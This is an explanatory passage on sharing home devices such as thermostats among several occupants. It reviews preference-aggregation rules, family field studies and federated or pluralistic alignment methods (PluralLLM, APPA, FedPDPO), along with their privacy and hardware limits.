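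Evidence from occupied homes is scarce. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only 43 days of peer-reviewed residential tests of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling, across four studies. They tested their own controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. It first learned to imitate past operation of the heat pump, then kept learning as it ran. It was designed to stay near the desired temperature and use less energy, and it did not train on preference pairs. For another month, the same house ran on model predictive control, an established method that plans ahead using a model of the building.

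Compared with a constant thermostat setting, and after adjusting for the weather, the learning controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) and the established method saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which saves more. The team estimated that installing the learning controller in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for the established method. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once while it was first adapting and twice around the middle of the month.

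## How can a device serve several people, and learn without collecting their data?

A chatbot can give two people different answers, but a thermostat has to set one temperature for everyone in the room. Even a system with perfect information about everyone's preferences would need a rule for choosing between them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a thermostat. Ana prefers 19°C, Ben 20°C and Carla 25°C. The table shows how many degrees the setting is from each person's preference under three rules.

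| Rule | Setting | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.3°C | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Median | 20°C | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest worst discomfort | 22°C | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The median favours Ana and Ben, who like the house cool, and leaves it five degrees too cold for Carla. The mean partly reflects how far Carla's preference is from theirs, but she is still the worst off. The last rule is the best of the three for Carla and the worst for Ana and Ben. If the household voted between 20°C and 22°C, Ana and Ben would choose 20°C and outvote her.

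As with reward models, the median resists exaggeration, but the last rule doesn't. If Carla claims to prefer 30°C, that rule gives 24.5°C, almost the temperature she really wants.

All three rules assume that being a degree away from their preferred temperature bothers everyone equally. *Towards Achieving Thermal Comfort through Physiologically Cloud based controlled HVAC System* (2022) describes averaging as common practice and suggests that people who are less sensitive to temperature should compromise more. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes* (2021) lists two other rules from earlier research. "Least misery" maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied person, which here means choosing 22°C. "Most pleasure" maximises the satisfaction of the most satisfied person, so 19°C, 20°C and 25°C tie because each suits somebody perfectly.

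### How real families settle it

For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 23 parents and 23 children about energy use at home. They did not test an algorithm, but the interviews show the kinds of disagreement one would have to handle. In one family, the mother kept the air conditioner at 27°C, so the children went to their father's room, which he kept at about 22°C. In another, the father limited the water heater to 42°C to avoid waste, the mother raised it to 50°C in winter, and he turned it back down. A system that recorded only the settings could not distinguish these disagreements from changes in a single household preference.

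Automation often left the work to someone else. Ten fathers had scheduled the air conditioners in their children's bedrooms. In one of these homes, the daughter fell asleep at a different time each night, so her mother had to wait and start the timer by hand.

Another mother had one son who was always hot and one who was always cold. She gave the hot one a thin blanket and a fan, and the cold one a thick blanket. A controller that searches only for the best temperature would never find this solution.

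Hong and colleagues recommend that home systems keep contested settings visible and easy to revise. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* and found a similar tension between personalisation and negotiation, since comfort depends partly on norms and empathy among people who live together.

Device records can easily miss such conflicts. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) found similar patterns of thermostat changes in single-occupant homes and in its full set of about 27,000 homes, and concluded that social factors had little visible effect. But a thermostat does not record when someone wants to change it and decides not to argue. *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2020) instead used two residents' temperature preferences and counted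 a conflict whenever they differed by more than 3°C, which happened in 53 of 352 overlapping uses of the air conditioner, or 15%. This figure depends heavily on the threshold and does not show how often the residents actually disagreed.

### Designs for shared homes

*FaiR-IoT* (2021) presents a controller that sets the heating to a weighted average of three simulated occupants' preferred temperatures and learns the weights by reinforcement learning. When the reward was total comfort, the controller gave all the weight to one occupant, probably because he was at home the most. Adding a fairness term to the reward made it shift priority between the occupants over time. Inequality in their weights fell roughly thirtyfold, but total comfort fell below its maximum. The fairness term measures influence rather than comfort, so an occupant could get a fair share of control while out at work.

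*Adaptive Multi-User Preference Aggregation Using MORL and Neural User Models* (Kalyanaraman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on five artificial users. The similarity between the system's settings and each user's preferences averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. When a user is dissatisfied, the system retrains the user model that most influenced the setting, which can be the wrong one. If Carla objects to 20°C, the system may retrain Ben's model even though it predicted his preference correctly.

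A voice assistant also has to work out whose preference applies. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates households of three people who prefer different temperatures. The residents' commands grow shorter over time, from a full instruction with a room and a temperature to a vague request to take care of the air conditioner. All ten language models tested did much worse on the short commands, and access to earlier conversations did not fully solve the problem. The test covers whether a model can identify what the speaker wants, but not what it should do if somebody else in the room wants the opposite.

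*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method closer to negotiation. Each user of a shared robot says whether an option is desirable, undesirable or neutral and gives reasons. If they disagree, an algorithm weighs the arguments for and against each option. In principle, one good reason, such as a sleeping baby, could outweigh two mild preferences.

### Federated learning

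One household produces little data, so a developer would like to learn from many. Normally that means uploading device logs, which can show when people sleep and when the house is empty. Federated learning avoids the upload:

1. A server sends the current model to each participant, called a client. A client could be a phone, a home or a whole organisation.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, which stays where it is.
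3. The client sends back its updated weights.
4. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to clients with more data, and sends out the result for another round.

Suppose one home has 300 preference pairs and another has 100. If training sets one model weight to 0.8 in the first home and 0.4 in the second, the server's new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Federated averaging works best when clients have different examples of the same thing. Two phones may hold different photographs of cats, but their owners agree on what a cat is. With preferences, two clients can label the same pair of responses in opposite ways. Ana's weights for technical detail and chattiness were (1, −1) and Ben's were (−1, 1), so a server that averages them gets (0, 0). This is the same useless compromise that pooling their data would produce, although the server never sees the data.

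### Predicting what a group prefers

Mahmoud Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Salma Elmalaki, at the University of California, Irvine, have studied this problem in a series of papers. They build on a model from *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO) (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). GPO is unrelated to the training algorithm GRPO.

GPO predicts how a group would answer a question from the group's answers to a few other questions. A language model first turns each pair of a question and a possible answer into an embedding. A small separate network then receives some of these embeddings, together with the share of the group that chose each answer. It also receives the embeddings for a new question and predicts the share that would choose each answer. For example, it might receive Germans' answers to ten questions about trade and predict that 60% of Germans would choose the first answer to an eleventh.

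The network trains on one group after another, with a random split between known and hidden answers each time. It can then predict a new group's answers without further training. Zhao and colleagues tested it on surveys of 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, and its predictions were on average 7.1% and 8.4% better, respectively, than those of the best alternative. A developer can use such predictions as a reward for training a language model.

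Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained the same network by federated learning, with each country in a survey as a client. The network converged in 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 passes through the data for ordinary training, which the team describes as 46% faster. But each round included six passes through every client's data, or about 3,800 in total, so the federated version did roughly three times as much computation.

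The federated network's predictions for new countries were about 4% better, perhaps because of this extra training. Its results were almost equally good for every country. The team measured this with a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. The index was close to 1 for both methods.

### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

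The next step was to train a language model on these predictions. The server's model answers survey questions, each group uses the PluralLLM network to score the answers, and the server combines the scores into a reward for PPO. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several ways of combining the scores, including the average, the minimum and an adaptive method that favours groups whose past scores were low. Using the minimum follows the same principle as MaxMin-RLHF.

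They recommend the adaptive method, but their results show little advantage for it. When the model had to predict the share of people choosing each answer, adaptive weighting and plain averaging were nearly tied. A likely reason is that the method switches to plain averaging whenever the fairness index is at least 0.9, and on the main measures the index was already 0.97 or higher before PPO began. When the model had to rank the answers and was rewarded for the number of positions it got right, adaptive weighting had the better average score, 0.61 against 0.58, but plain averaging was slightly better for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45.

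Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99, so that the adaptive method stays active for longer. APPA keeps a running score h for each group and gives group g the weight

α_g = exp( (1 − h_g)/0.1 ) / Σ exp( (1 − h_k)/0.1 )

where the sum runs over all the groups. For N groups with rewards r_g, the combined reward for an answer is

log( (1/N) · Σ exp( α_g · r_g ) )

Suppose two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The exponentials are e² = 7.4 and e⁴ = 54.6, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The model writes two answers. Answer X is worth 0.9 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, and answer Y is worth 0.5 and 0.9. Both answers have an average of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.5, so they tie under either rule. APPA gives X a combined reward of 0.29 and Y a combined reward of 0.49, so PPO makes answers like Y more likely.

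The server then updates each running score to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average reward in this round. Both groups averaged 0.7, so the scores become 0.78 and 0.62. In the next round, the second group's weight falls to 0.83.

The formula protects a group only because of that group's past scores. If both groups had the same running score, each would have a weight of 0.5. An answer worth 0.9 to one group and 0.5 to the other would then get 0.355, slightly more than the 0.350 for an answer worth 0.7 to both.

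APPA improved the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. The first row of the table shows that case, and the other rows show some of the others. The scores in the last row use a different scale from the rest.

| Task and model | Before PPO | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, countries, Gemma 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking, countries, Llama 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
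| Ranking, US groups, Gemma 2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Ranking, US groups, Llama 3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Predicting shares, countries, Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |

APPA did better than averaging in every row, but usually by much less than 28%. In the first row, supervised fine-tuning on majority answers had already damaged the model. The worst-served country scored 0.434 before any training, and APPA improved on that score by 6%. For American groups, taking the minimum sometimes protected the worst-served group better than APPA did.

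These results provide little evidence about connected devices. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and chose among fixed answers to opinion questions. The questions for every country came from one common list, whereas each home has its own devices and routines, and a home's log records only what people did. The PluralLLM network supplied both the training rewards and the target answers for the final test, so nobody checked whether real people preferred the trained model's answers.

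Each client was a whole country whose answers a polling organisation had already collected and combined. If each home were a client, its hub would first have to combine Ana's, Ben's and Carla's preferences, and federated learning does not provide a way to do that.

### Sharing only part of the model

Another option is to share what clients have in common and keep the rest personal. *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO. Every client has the same fixed language model, and clients send their LoRA adapters to the server for averaging. Three other parts never leave the client: a small network that balances shared and local information, the model's output layer, and a reward head that scores answers directly.

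In each round, the client first trains its personal parts with the adapter fixed, then trains the adapter with the personal parts fixed. The loss is

−log σ( β · ( Δ + w · s · Δ_r ) )

Δ is the usual DPO difference between the log-probability gains of the chosen and rejected answers, and Δ_r is the difference between their scores from the client's own reward head. The factor s puts the two on the same scale, and w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. If Δ is typically five times as large as Δ_r, then s is 5. With Δ = 1, Δ_r = 0.2 and w = 1, the total is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, which is twice the margin without the reward head.

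The table shows how often the trained models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Method | Film reviews, 10 clients | Code security, 11 clients | Three different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with plain federated averaging | 76.5% | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| Best earlier personalised method | 80.4% | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| FedPDPO | 85.2% | 92.8% | 73.4% |

Without the reward head, accuracy on film reviews fell from 85.2% to 81.9%. The main tests used DistilGPT2, a very small model by current standards, but a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave similar results on the three datasets. The clients differed mainly in subject matter. In the last column, one client had web research questions, one had programming tasks and one had general instructions. This is easier to handle than a conflict in which two clients choose opposite answers to the same request. The comparison also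 leaves out models trained on one client's data alone, so it does not show how much each client gained from taking part.

### Learning from a user's corrections

A device that trains locally needs preference pairs, and few people will label them at home. *Personalizing AI Models Using Low-rank Adaptation and Direct Preference Optimization* (Ganesh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the corrections that people make anyway. With permission, the system records how a user edits the model's suggestions and trains a LoRA adapter on the edits with DPO. The edited version can serve as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, so if an assistant suggests 24°C and Ana changes it to 22°C, her edit supplies a pair. The proposal is a short technical disclosure that reports no test results.

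An edit is better evidence than the rejected actions that DevPiolt's rules generate, because Ana actually turned the suggestion down. In a shared home, though, the system must also know who made the edit. The couple with the water heater would produce opposite pairs, which cancel out if there are equal numbers of each. If one partner stops making edits, the adapter will learn the other's preferences.

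### What the updates reveal

Keeping data at home does not keep it entirely secret. Srewa and colleagues note in *PluralLLM* that an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from shared model parameters. For example, suppose a simple reward model's weights for warmth and noise start at zero, and Ana picks a setting that is one point cooler and one point noisier than the alternative. One training step of size 1 changes the weights by (−0.5, 0.5). Anyone who sees this update can tell that she chose the cooler, noisier setting. An update based on thousands of choices reveals less about each one, but it still reveals the household's general tastes.

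APPA's clients send rewards instead of weights, but the rewards can reveal just as much. One of the reward measures in *APPA* is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the model's predicted shares and the group's. Suppose a group's shares for three answers are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the server submits three predictions, each giving 100% to a different answer, it receives rewards of 0.94, 0.72 and 0.57. Doubling each reward and subtracting 1 gives numbers in the ratio 6:3:1, the same ratio as the group's shares. Revealing these shares would matter for a family, though it hardly matters for a national survey that is already published.

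One of the two standard protections is secure aggregation, in which clients add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total. One home might send 0.5 + 7.3 and another −0.2 − 7.3, so the server learns only that the sum is 0.3. The server then can't see each client's performance, which APPA uses to set its weights.

Differential privacy limits the size of each client's update and adds random noise that does not cancel exactly. If each home adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a weight, the noise in the average is 0.1 for 100 homes and 0.01 for 10,000. The noise would hide a common preference that shifts the average by 0.05 among 100 homes, but the preference would be clear among 10,000. If only 1% of the 10,000 homes had that preference, the shift would be 0.0005 and the noise would hide it. Differential privacy therefore most affects people with unusual preferences,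 whom personalisation is supposed to help. The training procedures described for PluralLLM, APPA and FedPDPO include neither protection, so their results don't measure this effect.

### Can a home device do the training?

None of these experiments ran on home hardware. PluralLLM and each APPA run used a data-centre graphics processor. Zhu and colleagues simulated all their clients in turn on one powerful desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

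These models need a lot of memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 1.1 billion parameters takes up 2.2 GB, and DevPiolt's 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB. Training needs more. Storing the weights in 4 bits, as in the APPA experiments during PPO, cuts these figures to about a quarter. The GPO network is much smaller, but the embeddings it used in PluralLLM came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes up 14 GB at 16 bits.

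An update to an adapter with a million 16-bit weights is only 2 MB, but sending one in each of the 634 rounds PluralLLM needed would mean uploading about 1.3 GB from every home. PluralLLM's experiment also assumed that every client took part in every round, but real devices are often switched off or offline.

Yu and colleagues, who built IoTGPT, list a lightweight language model for the home as future work that could reduce delays and privacy risks. A household may not need a language model for a thermostat. A few weights per person for temperature, noise and cost would fit on almost any device, which could update them after each correction without sending anything to a server.
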